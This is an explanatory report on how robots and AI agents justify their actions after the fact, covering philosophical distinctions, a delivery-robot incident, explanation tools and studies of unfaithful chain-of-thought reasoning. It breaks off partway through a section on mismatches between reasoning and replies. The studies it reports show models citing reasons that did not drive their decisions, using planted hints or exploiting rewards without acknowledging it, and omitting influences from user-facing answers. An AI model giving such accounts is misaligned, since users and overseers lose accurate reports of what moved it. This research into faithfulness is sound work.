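# When robots and AI agents justify their actions after the fact: how justifications part from decisions, what they do to blame, and how to check them

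## What it means for a machine to justify what it did

A post-hoc justification is an account, composed after an action, that cites norms or values to show that the action was acceptable. A norm is a shared rule or expectation about what may, must or must not be done, such as a traffic law or the custom of queueing. This report uses "agents" to mean robots and software systems that choose and carry out actions with some independence. Agents can now justify their actions fluently, as people do, but their accounts may have no connection with the process that chose the action.

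Suppose a hospital delivery robot is carrying medicine from the pharmacy to a distant ward. It takes the shortest route, through another ward that is closed to robots during rest hours. When a nurse asks why, the robot answers that the medicine was urgent. The medicine was urgent, but that had no part in the choice of route. The planner, the software that picks the robot's path, chose the shortcut because the battery was low, and would have done the same with routine supplies on board.

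### Explanation, justification, excuse

An explanation is an account of why an action happened. "The battery was low and this was the shortest way" explains why the robot took its route, but not whether it should have. A justification adds a claim about norms, such as that the shortcut was acceptable because getting urgent medicine to a patient matters more than an undisturbed rest hour. An excuse concedes that the action was wrong but denies full responsibility for it. The robot would have been making an excuse if it had said that its map did not mark the ward as closed.

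The philosopher J. L. Austin gave the classic account of the difference between justification and excuse in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). Someone who drops a tea-tray might offer the justification that an emotional storm was about to break out, which defends the drop as a good thing to have done in the circumstances. She might instead offer the excuse that there was a wasp, which defends only her own part in it. Austin traced the difference to two things that people confuse under the word "blame". One is disapproval of the act, which a justification answers. The other is how far the person was responsible for an act that everyone agrees was bad, which calls for an excuse. The sociologists Scott and Lyman made much the same distinction in 1968. In their definitions, which Poulson (2017) quotes, someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad.

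Austin also warned that excuses and justifications can be very close. A person who pleads that he had no choice offers an excuse, or perhaps a justification, and may still accept responsibility. If the hospital robot cites its low battery only as a cause, it gives an explanation. If it adds that a longer route would have left it without power in a corridor, blocking the beds, the low battery becomes part of a justification. If it adds instead that the night staff forgot to plug it in, the low battery supports an excuse. The same fact can serve in all three kinds of account, depending on what the speaker claims about the norm and about responsibility.

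People expect reasons that justify a violation if they take it to be intentional, and causes that excuse it if they take it to be unintentional. The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz apply this to robots in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), distinguishing actions that a robot executed as planned from behaviour that departed from the plan. The shortcut through the ward was planned, so a nurse who asks about it expects a reason. A report of a slipping wheel would seem to her the wrong sort of answer, even if a wheel had slipped.

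### The reason that favours an action and the reason behind it

A second distinction is between two kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations on which someone acted. Its example is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a company that makes low-sugar drinks. Reducing child obesity would still be a good reason for the tax, but it would not be the reason she acted on.

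The robot's case is like the corrupt minister's, but without the corruption. Urgency was a normative reason for the shortcut, while the low battery was the motivating one. Both facts were true at the time and stored in the robot's memory, but that does not make urgency the reason it acted. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who sees two reasons to hoover early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and who acts on only one of them. The philosopher Donald Davidson used cases like this to argue, influentially, that if a person can have two reasons and act on one, the reason acted on must be the one that caused the action. In the hospital, the routine-supplies condition shows that urgency was not the cause, because the robot still goes through the ward without it.

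A normative reason can be true and relevant and still fail to justify an action, because other reasons may outweigh it. Urgency counts for the shortcut and the patients' sleep counts against it, so whether the robot was permitted to enter depends on how the two weigh against each other. The term "motivating reason" needs a different meaning for machines. Philosophers reserve it for considerations in light of which someone acts, and it is doubtful that a route planner considers anything. For a machine, the term has to mean the factor that plays this part in its decision process. An engineer can investigate which factor that was without taking a view on whether machines have minds.

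When the nurse asked why, the robot gave her a normative reason, phrased so that anyone would take it for a motivating one. People disagree about whether a justification must give the motivating reason or only a good normative one.

### Late, false and deceptive accounts

An account can be after the fact, false or deceitful without being either of the other two. Yet critics often use "post hoc" as a term of abuse, as though an account given afterwards must be invented.

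An account given after an action can still be accurate, and Pat Langley's *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (2019) describes how. While the agent is deciding, it generates and evaluates alternatives. It stores an indexed trace of the options it considered and why it favoured one. When someone asks about the action, the agent turns the question into a search of that memory and puts the relevant part into words, so the account draws on a record made during the decision. A hospital robot built this way would have told the nurse about the battery. An account given before the action can also be wrong. If the actual robot had announced "urgent medicine" at the ward door before going in, the announcement would have been just as wrong about the planner.

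Here, an account is false if it misreports what produced the action, even if every statement in it is true, as in the robot's answer. Such an account is usually called a post-hoc rationalization, meaning a justification composed after the decision that gives the agent a reason that did not produce the action. This can happen without anyone intending to mislead. Suppose the component that writes the robot's answers receives the delivery order and the ward rules but has no access to the planner's calculations. When someone asks for a reason, the component generates the best one its inputs support, without concealing the real one.

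Deceit also requires that somebody aims to make the listener believe something false. A manufacturer that knew about the battery rule, and wrote the line about urgent medicine to avoid complaints, would be deceiving the nurse through the robot. She would hear the same words whether or not anyone meant to mislead her, so she could not tell the difference by listening, and her belief about the planner would be equally mistaken either way. This may be why Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, object without requiring proof of intent. Where norms do not guide a robot's behaviour, they write, explanations that cite norms become "crass and manipulative", because nothing connects the norm cited with how the system chose. "Manipulative" is a strong word for a robot that does not intend to manipulate anyone, but it seems a fair description of what such answers do to the people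 who rely on them.

An account is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the action, and plausible if it sounds convincing to its audience. "The medicine was urgent" is plausible but unfaithful. A printout of the planner's cost function would be faithful but nearly useless to a nurse. A faithful account need not be complete. Arnold and colleagues accept that no explanation can include every cause of an action and that the questioner's interests determine which causes to single out, but they require the explanation to be accurate about the causes it does single out.

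Langley asks whether we should accept "plausible post hoc rationalizations" from an agent whose decision procedure nobody can interpret, and answers that only genuine insight into why the agent acted should count. He accepts that this standard rules out opaque policies learnt from large training sets, which make up a great deal of what engineers now build.

### Why anyone wants a robot that can justify itself

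Some robot ethicists want robots to offer moral reasons, though robots that never did so would avoid the whole difficulty. Their argument starts from conflicts between norms. Scheutz and Malle argued in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014) that human obligations form a partly inconsistent network, so no agent living among people can meet all of them. People work out which obligation to drop, and use the reasons they reach both to make the decision and to justify it to others, which may help them avoid or soften blame.

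Their example is a care robot looking after a largely immobile patient at home. The patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The robot must keep the patient's pain as low as possible, but it must also get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any drug, and the connection is down. If O stands for "it is obligatory that", the robot can derive both O(give the drug) and O(do not give the drug), and it cannot do both. The rules themselves produced the conflict, so following them more carefully will not resolve it.

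Scheutz and Malle sketch a way out based on the principle that "ought" implies "can". The robot can be obliged to obtain permission only if it is possible to obtain it. It isn't possible, so the obligation lapses and, they say, so does the ban on acting without permission. The robot would record this reasoning and give it to the supervisor afterwards. The last step of the argument looks weak, since a rule that requires permission may be meant to hold precisely when nobody answers. The example is still a useful model of justification. Although the supervisor hears the reasoning late, it is the same reasoning the robot used to decide, so she can find the weak step and correct the robot. If the robot had invented a reason, she would be correcting something that had no influence on what it did.

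In their 2015 paper, Malle and Scheutz treat this ability as part of moral competence, which has five elements: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect (detecting violations and judging who is to blame), moral decision making and action, and moral communication, which includes explaining one's own conduct. They are listing what ordinary people expect of one another, and will probably come to expect of robots, rather than defining true morality. A machine may have some elements and lack others. They suggest, as a prediction rather than an experimental result, that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if they perceive that it has norms and at least one of the other four elements. The hospital robot has moral communication but makes no moral decisions when it plans its route. If they are right, its one good sentence could be enough for people to treat it as an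 agent that weighs patients' rest against patients' need.

Langley's aim is closer to engineering. He argues that before society accepts autonomous machines, they will have to communicate their decisions in ways that "convince us they actually share our aims". He imagines a driver who speeds, runs red lights and at one point drives on the pavement to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, then explains that a life was at stake. An agent that could do the same would have justified agency, which Langley defines as following society's norms and explaining one's activities in those terms. He hypothesizes that this needs no extra machinery if an agent can explain its decisions and has norms that enter its planning much as goals do.

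Langley proposes to test the hypothesis by adding the two abilities to an agent separately, merging them, and seeing whether the agent then gives acceptable normative explanations. But judges who rated only acceptability would pass the hospital robot's answer. By Langley's own standard, the test would also have to compare the answers with the stored traces.

### The robot on the kerb ramp

In October 2019, a Starship Technologies delivery robot stood on a kerb ramp on Forbes Avenue in Pittsburgh while Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was trying to get off the road. According to her account, carried by the disability-journalism centre NCDJ, the robot did not move as the walk signal ended, and she was still in the street when the traffic light turned green, but she managed to squeeze past onto the pavement. The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due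 to safety concerns* (2019) reports that the University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of the robots the same day.

The robot gave no account of what it did, but people gave several. Arnold and colleagues write that its design had it wait there for the crossing light. A Starship spokesman told The Pitt News that the company intends its robots to wait behind the ramp, apologised, and blamed a mapping error at that intersection. In both accounts the robot was waiting to cross, but they differ on whether it was waiting in the right place. The spokesman gave an excuse in Austin's sense, since he said that the robot should not have been there and that a faulty map was the cause. Starship also said in a statement to The Spoon, the trade site that published *Starships Robots Pulled from University of Pittsburgh After Accessibility Incident*, that footage confirmed Ackerman could reach the pavement.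 Here the company was disputing how bad the event was, which is neither an excuse nor a justification. Its statement is compatible with Ackerman's own account, in which she got through with difficulty and in front of traffic. Tests resumed after Starship changed its software, and the university declared the service operational in January, according to a Fast Company report quoted in Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

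If the robot had been able to talk and Ackerman had asked why it was blocking her, a faithful answer would have been that it was waiting for the signal at the point marked on its map. Arnold and colleagues use the case to illustrate a system that has no concept of a norm against blocking others. Such a robot has no reason for blocking someone, because its decision does not take blocking into account. A language component added to the robot could still have given a reason, perhaps that it was keeping the crossing clear for everyone's safety.

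## How a justification comes to be produced separately from the decision

The Starship robot had no language component, so people explained its actions. Engineers who want a robot to explain its own actions often add such a component to a machine that already works. The planner or policy (a policy is the rule, usually learnt, that maps situations to actions) still chooses the actions. The new component's inputs limit what it can accurately report. They may be examples of human talk, the decision system's outputs or logs, or just the conversation so far. Each of these omits something that influenced the choice of action, some much more than others.

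### An explainer trained on how people talk

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, in *Rationalization*, introduced "AI rationalization", which means explaining an autonomous system's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They said openly that these explanations were not meant as accurate reports. They argued that people sometimes lack full conscious access to their reasons for acting and produce plausible ones when pressed. Listeners accept these reasons as giving some insight into the speaker's mind, and the researchers suggested that a machine's explanations might be useful in the same way.

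The test bed was Frogger, an arcade game in which the player crosses from the bottom of the screen to the top, avoiding cars and riding on logs. The agent can move in four directions or stand still. A program that learns by trial and reward does not learn Frogger the way people do, and a truthful account of a move might be only that it had the highest estimated value.

To get sentences that sounded more human, the team recruited 12 people on three continents to think aloud while playing. The players matched their remarks to particular moves, which gave 225 pairs of action and remark. The team used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules for generating similar sentences in given circumstances, so that they had correct answers to score against. The grammar works from a triple (s₁, a, s₂), where s₁ is the situation before the move, a is the move, and s₂ is the situation after it. A situation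 consists of the agent's coordinates and the map's layout. The team then trained an encoder-decoder network, a type of neural network used in machine translation, to turn triples into sentences. The encoder compresses the triple into a list of numbers, and the decoder writes a sentence from it.

On examples held back from training, the network's sentence matched the right grammar rule 77.7% of the time on a map with few obstacles, 68.7% on a fuller map and 80% on the fullest. Always choosing the most common rule scored about 17% to 20%. A sentence counted as correct if it was the sort the grammar would generate for that triple. Because the grammar came from human players, a high score means that the sentence suits the situation. The sentence carries no information about why the agent moved, because the triple doesn't include the values that determined the move. If one agent moved left to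 dodge a car and another moved left because of a quirk in its training, both would get the same sentence.

In a second experiment, 53 adults imagined being confined to a protective dome and relying on robots to fetch their food. They watched three robots behave identically. One gave rationalizations, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed the numerical values of its options. Participants most often ranked the rationalizing robot first for satisfaction and the numerical robot last, though the numerical robot probably came closest to reporting what determined its moves. All the differences between robots were statistically significant. One participant praised the rationalizing robot for showing "what it's doing and why", but nothing in the design made its sentences report why it acted.

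Ehsan and colleagues openly describe rationalization as "sacrificing absolute accuracy for real-time response", and they list rapport, confidence and speed among its benefits. They add that a rationalization must still give some insight into what the agent is doing, and that other techniques may have to supplement it where people need a deeper or more accurate explanation. But they also hope to see the method used in healthcare and military robots, where people would probably need such explanations often. As a next step, they proposed adding more and more error to the rationalizations to find out how inaccurate they could get before confidence and rapport suffered.

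The Frogger sentences are explanations rather than justifications, since they cite no norms. The same method would work just as well for producing justifications. If the training corpus included remarks by nurses who had cut through a quiet ward, many of those remarks would presumably mention an urgent patient. A network trained on them would produce the hospital robot's statement about urgent medicine without any information about the battery.

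### A simple model fitted to a complicated one

Another approach starts from what the decision system does. Its best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, come from work on prediction models, such as those that banks use to decide on loans. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe LIME through an applicant called Steve, whom a complex model has turned down. LIME runs the model on many slightly altered versions of Steve's application and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to his. The formula is a weighted sum:

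g(x) = w₀ + w₁ · income + w₂ · debt + …

LIME picks the weights so that g agrees with the complex model on cases similar to Steve's. The bank can then use the weights to justify the decision to Steve, for instance by telling him that he would have got the loan if his income had been a certain percentage higher.

Babic and colleagues think the most telling objection is that these weights hold for Steve but not for the next applicant. A straight line can closely approximate a curve near one point, but not everywhere. Suppose a model computes y = x². Near x = 1 the best straight line is y = 2x − 1, and near x = 3 it is y = 6x − 9. An applicant with x = 1 would hear that the factor has a weight of 2, and an applicant with x = 3 would hear that it has a weight of 6. Neither weight appears in the model, which just multiplies x by itself, so each applicant would get a formula that fits their own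 case without learning how the model works.

SHAP uses a method from cooperative game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. Babic and colleagues illustrate the method with two friends sharing a taxi that costs 20 dollars. If Alice, who has the better customer rating, books first, the fare is 10 dollars and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob books first, the fare is 15 dollars and adding Alice costs another 5. Each friend's share is the average over the two orders, which is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.50 dollars for Alice and (10 + 15)/2 = 12.50 dollars for Bob. SHAP treats the inputs as the passengers and the prediction as the fare, and estimates each input's share. The shares add up to the prediction, but the model may not have computed the prediction as a sum.

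Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalization of the decision. That seems right when someone presents the weights as the model's own reasoning, but it is a little too harsh as a description of the weights themselves, which do depend on how the model behaves. If an engineer ran LIME on the hospital robot's planner and the fit was good, battery level would get a large weight and urgency a weight near zero, which no collection of nurses' remarks could have shown. The engineer still would not know what computation the planner ran, because many different computations give the same outputs around a single case, and the formula is fitted only to those outputs.

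Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to agents that act over time. They observe an agent's situations and actions and train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no checks, to imitate it. To explain an action, they trace the tree's checks for that situation and have a large language model (LLM) put them into a sentence. They acknowledge that the sentence is not guaranteed to represent the agent's actual decision process, but argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful to its audience. Such an explanation may be enough for predicting what a robot will do next. It is less suitable for finding out whether the robot took a rule into account, because a tree can predict the agent's actions well using checks that the agent never makes.

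### A narrator that reads the logs

An LLM can also write directly from a robot's recordings. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes RONAR, a system that does this for a one-armed home robot that does chores such as putting a dirty cup in the sink. RONAR takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and the status of its task planner. It picks out moments when the image or the joints change a lot, or when the planner moves to a new state. For each moment it compiles three summaries, which cover the robot's surroundings, what its parts are doing, and its progress through its list of sub-goals. An LLM then combines the summaries with the narration so far and writes the next instalment, in as much detail as the user has asked for. An earlier system, REFLECT (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), similarly condenses images, sound and robot states into a summary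 and asks an LLM why a task failed.

RONAR has partial access to the planner because it receives the sub-goals, so it can correctly report that the robot is now heading for the sink. But a list of sub-goals does not include the planner's grounds for choosing them or the options it rejected. This matters less for explaining why something went wrong, which is the main purpose of both systems. A dropped cup usually has a cause that a camera or a joint sensor can detect, and Wang and colleagues had experts label the causes of 76 failures to check RONAR's answers. The cause of a choice, however, lies inside the planner. In user studies with 24 people, RONAR's narrations scored 4.5 out of 5 overall, but the participants rated naturalness, informativeness and coherence, and a narrator could score well on all three while getting the planner's reasons wrong.

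When the record of an agent's behavior fits more than one reason, an LLM asked to explain it may give the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents followed a "rescue" strategy and dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them. Others followed a "search" strategy and explored every room first. The researchers asked GPT-4, then a leading model, to explain moves that fit both strategies, 20 for each strategy. When the agents were searching and GPT-4 had the decision tree's path, it named the right strategy 90% of the time. When it had only examples of the agent's situations and actions, it assumed that the agents were rescuing and never named the right strategy. With the same prompt, it was right 60% of the time about agents that really were rescuing, so anyone who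 tested it only on those agents would have thought it fairly competent.

Twenty moves is a small sample, and a newer model might make better use of the examples. But when a record fits two reasons equally well, any model has to guess. GPT-4 chose the purpose one would expect of an agent on a rescue mission, which is also the more creditable one if people are under the rubble. The hospital robot's logs would contain an urgent order, a low battery and a route through a closed ward. If the same tendency holds there, an LLM given those logs would cite the urgent order.

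Explanations can be tied more closely to the program running the robot. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, fill fixed sentence templates with the names of the steps that failed in that program, which gives clumsy but traceable sentences about why the robot could not pick up a screw. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) cites a user study that found LLM-generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than templated ones. The Frogger rankings therefore do not show that people will always favour fluency, especially as neither of the robots compared with the rationalizing one gave a reason in words.

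### Asking the model that acted

Agents built on LLMs might seem to escape the problem, because the same model chooses the action and explains it. Such an agent acts by writing text, some of which other software carries out as commands, for instance to search a database or send a message. When a user asks why it did something, the model continues the same text. Let c be the conversation up to the decision, a the action and q the user's question. The model then draws its account e from the probability distribution

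p(e | c, a, q)

The model's input includes the action and the question of why the agent took it. The model writes a likely continuation, and a good reason for the action is likely whether or not it was the reason the agent acted. If the context also contains a rule that the action broke, a reason that excuses or outweighs the breach becomes likely too.

A model's account of its decision may have no connection to the computation that chose the action. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model produces explanations of itself by the same process as its other outputs, without access to information about how it reached the earlier ones. This may be slightly too strong. In a transformer, the architecture behind most LLMs, the computation for each new word can draw on internal states computed for earlier words, so some trace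 of the decision may still be available. But ordinary training does not compare the model's accounts with those states, so there is little reason to expect the accounts to report them. If the software has trimmed or summarized the conversation in the meantime, or passes the question to a different model, much of the trace will be gone.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of a justification produced separately from the decision. The experiment simulated teams of security monitors, all running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that had to escalate or dismiss an alert. Each monitor wrote an answer and a one-sentence reason. The software drew the action at random, weighted by the probabilities the model gave to the two options, rather than using the written answer. A monitor could therefore argue for dismissing the alert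 while the draw came out as "escalate". When that happened, the software discarded the argument and, if other monitors were going to see a reason, could ask the model for a new one that fitted the drawn action.

| | Reasons visible to other monitors | Reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by honest monitors | 92,874 | 51,482 |
| Written reason contradicted the drawn action | 27.2% | 3.3% |
| Model wrote a new reason to fit the action | 11.0% | 0% |
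| No reason remained | 16.2% | 3.3% |

Magistrali and Shani call the new reasons post hoc justifications. Where reasons were visible, the original reason was passed on unchanged in about 73% of decisions. So of all the reasons honest monitors passed on, the model had written roughly 13% to suit an action that was already fixed.

These rates describe the researchers' procedure and don't measure how often language models rationalize. Drawing the action separately from the text creates contradictions by itself, particularly when the two options are almost equally likely. The researchers also warn that the discarding and rewriting were by-products of their method rather than something they varied on purpose. The case is useful because the cause of each action is known. The evidence in the alert influenced the odds, so a rewritten reason might well mention something relevant, but a random number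 determined which action was chosen. In about 10,000 cases, the model still gave a reason why that action was the right one.

### Reasons written before the action

An obvious remedy is to have the model write its reasons first and act afterwards. Many models now do this, in a passage of intermediate text known as a chain of thought. The order of the text does not settle the order of causes, though, as Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, explain for self-driving cars. The models they study take in camera images, write some reasoning and then output a path for the car. If o is what the cameras show, z the written reasoning and a the path, the model works like this:

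p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) · p(a | z, o)

In the last factor, the path depends on the reasoning and also directly on the images, so a model can satisfy this equation while computing the path from the images alone. For the decision to depend on the images only through the written reasoning, the last factor would have to be p(a | z).

Under Foutter and colleagues' criterion, a car's reasoning determines its decision if changing the reasoning changes the plan to match. If "keep lane" is replaced with "turn right" in the reasoning, the car should plan a right turn, whatever the images show. Because such interventions are generally impractical to train on, they use a weaker check of whether the description of the scene matches the images, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the path carries out the justification. They prove that reasoning that determines the decision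 will pass, provided the checker makes no mistakes. But a model can also write reasoning that passes every check and then compute the path without using it. In that case, "the adjacent lane is clear, so I am changing lanes" would be a rationalization, even though it appeared before the car moved.

A robot's words and movements can also diverge later, when it carries out its plan. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes robots whose low-level actions don't produce the result stated in their written plan, and calls this the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". For example, a robot might write that it will pick up the red cup and then close its gripper on the blue one. Anyone watching can see this error, but they can't tell by watching when an action matches the text and has a different cause.

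Some direct evidence suggests that models can settle on an action before they start to write. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two small open models deciding whether to use a software tool. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, and applied it just before the first word of reasoning. It predicted the decision with a score above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe can also predict models' answers to reasoning problems before the reasoning begins.

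Esakkiraja and colleagues also altered the early signal to test whether it affects the decision or only predicts it. They took the average activations before decisions to use a tool, subtracted the average before decisions not to, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it ran. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and whether the change pushed the model toward or away from using a tool. Adding a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

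In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available sets the volume. Without the push, the model reasons that it cannot play music and tells the user so. With the push, it writes that perhaps the user wants the song, that it has only the volume tool, and that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100". Two other language models classified the altered responses. For one model on one set of tasks, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which the push had produced a tool call, and in 53 of those they judged that the reasoning relied on invented facts, values or intentions.

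The push continued while the model was writing, so it may have distorted the reasoning directly as well as the decision that the reasoning defends. Pushing the models away from using a tool led less often to invention and more often to long hesitation or wavering. The probe's early reading agreed with its reading at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, but in the remaining cases it changed along the way. The written reasoning seems to influence some decisions substantially and others very little, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

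### When accounts earn rewards for pleasing

So far the gap between account and decision has come from missing information, but training can widen it. Developers commonly adjust language models using ratings of their outputs, and a listener who rates a justification normally sees the situation c, the action a and the account e, but not the factor m that moved the agent. Her rating can be written r(e, c, a), so the same account earns the highest rating whatever m was. If nurses rated the hospital robot's answers, they would probably prefer "the medicine was urgent" to "my battery was low". Training on those ratings would push the robot towards the first answer on every trip with urgent medicine on board, including trips where it chose the route because its battery was low. Ratings can favour the truth only if listeners have some way of finding out about m, such as a log they can check, or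 if the true reason is also the one they like best.

Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute the plausibility of models' accounts of themselves partly to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter their users, and partly to training that optimizes for coherent and helpful responses. Their opinion paper summarizes other people's studies and does not test whether rewarding accounts for approval makes them less faithful. Zhang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that listeners could correct such a problem themselves. Their 29 participants marked false statements and faulty logic in explanations of the search-and-rescue agents, but their marks had no significant relation to the errors actually present. If people in that position rated explanations, they would reward an invented reason about as readily as a true one.

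Leaving the account out of the reward does not make it faithful either. Foutter and colleagues compared a driving model before and after further training that improved its driving. An annotator judged the reasoning of both versions on 200 scenes. The training often brought the car's path closer to an expert driver's even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. The researchers call the link between reasoning quality and driving inconclusive, which is fair for a comparison of this size. One would expect this pattern if the reward changed the path and left the text largely unaffected.

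They then trained a model with a critic called Pinocchio, which rewards reasoning for matching the images and for being consistent from step to step. Scores for faithfulness rose by 18% over a model trained only to reduce errors in the path, and by 4% over one trained with the leading existing method. But the critic compares only the images, text and path, not the computation in between, and the researchers' own proof implies that a model could satisfy it with reasoning that has no effect on the path. A better sign is that the trained model responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to altered scenes, such as one with an obstacle removed, which suggests that the reward changed more than the wording of its reasoning.

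Esakkiraja and colleagues propose a training reward that penalizes a model whenever a probe of its internal state can confidently read its decision before the reasoning begins. They hope this would make the model reach its decision through the reasoning, but they have not yet tried it. One risk is that the model would still decide just as early, and training would only make the decision harder for the probe to read.

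## Evidence that stated reasons differ from what moved the agent

To show that a stated reason did not produce a model's decision, an experimenter has to know what did. Experimenters usually plant a cause by asking a question twice, the second time with one addition, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the remark probably caused the change, and the experimenter can check whether the model's stated reasons mention the expert. Most measurements come from experiments like this, which use exam questions. Tests on models that drive cars are newer and fewer.

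### Hints that change the answer

Turpin and colleagues made the method well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed models a few solved examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on the next question and wrote step-by-step arguments for it that left out the pattern. With GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36%. In another test, closer to moral justification, the models answered questions about people in short, ambiguous stories and defended answers that fitted a social stereotype without mentioning the stereotype. Both models are long obsolete, but later researchers have kept the design.

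In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied this method to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They planted six kinds of hint in exam questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives their main results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that included it, so the models were not omitting it for brevity. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they exploited them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This matters for agents because developers also train them by rewarding outcomes.

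Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) from nine developers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched from its original answer to the one the hint suggested. The hint that only reordered the options rarely had this effect. The other five added text, and they changed the answer this way 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought in each of these cases acknowledged relying on the hint. It judged that 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

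| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keyword search and three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
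| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two ways of scoring disagree most about the professor. The keyword search accepted any chain of thought with a phrase such as "the professor believes", while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. The keyword search would therefore accept an account that mentioned the professor, worked through some chemistry to the professor's answer and credited the chemistry. The stricter question is better for judging a justification, since the hospital robot could mention its low battery in passing and still give the wrong reason for its route. But the stricter question is also harder to answer reliably, and a gap of 43 percentage points between two reasonable methods is too large for anyone to rely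 on a single rate.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints it used 39% of the time in the Anthropic study and 74.8% of the time in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader standard for acknowledgement, so it is not good evidence of progress. Some of the failures to acknowledge a hint may also be spurious. Young ran each version of a question once, so a few models may have switched to the suggested answer by chance, in which case the hint had no influence to acknowledge.

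The order of the rows is more informative than the percentages. Models were more willing to acknowledge using a stolen answer key than deferring to an expert or to their own past choice. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Models may mention dubious hints, rather than hide them, because such hints stand out more. The result for past choices is a particular concern for agents, because an agent that works through a task in many steps nearly always has its own earlier choices in front of it. Models acknowledged this influence least, though it also had the fewest cases.

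This kind of measurement is easier with an exam question, which has one planted hint, one answer, and a run without the hint for comparison. An agent halfway through a task has read files, tool outputs and instructions, any of which may have affected what it did, and its developers seldom have a second run that differs in only one respect. The experiments show that models can act on one thing and cite another, but they don't establish how often a delivery robot or a coding agent does so.

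### What the model writes for itself and what it tells the user

People who ask an agent for a reason often see only its final message, not its chain of thought. Young therefore searched the two separately for words connected with the hint. On average, the words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and about 28.6% of the final answers. The gap was widest in models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, where the words appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and none of the answers. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 99.3% and 79.9%.

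The data don't quite support Young's suggestion that models recognize the hint's influence and "systematically suppress" it in what they tell the user. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask for reasons, so a reply with just a letter and a line of chemistry leaves out a lot without suppressing anything. A fairer test would ask the model afterwards why it chose B. Still, a user who sees only the final message misses most of the evidence that the hint played a part, and nothing in the message alerts her to that.

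Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, compared the content of models' chains of thought with that of their replies. They tested eight small open models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, mostly on competition mathematics. They looked for three kinds of mismatch. In self-disagreement, the chain of thought reaches one answer and the reply gives another. In post-hoc rationalization, as they define it, the answers agree but the reply describes a different route to it. For example, one model wrote in its chain of thought that its result was not among the options and that there might be a typing error, then told the user that the correct option, based on the information provided, was A. In withholding, neither text mentions a cue that had changed the answer.

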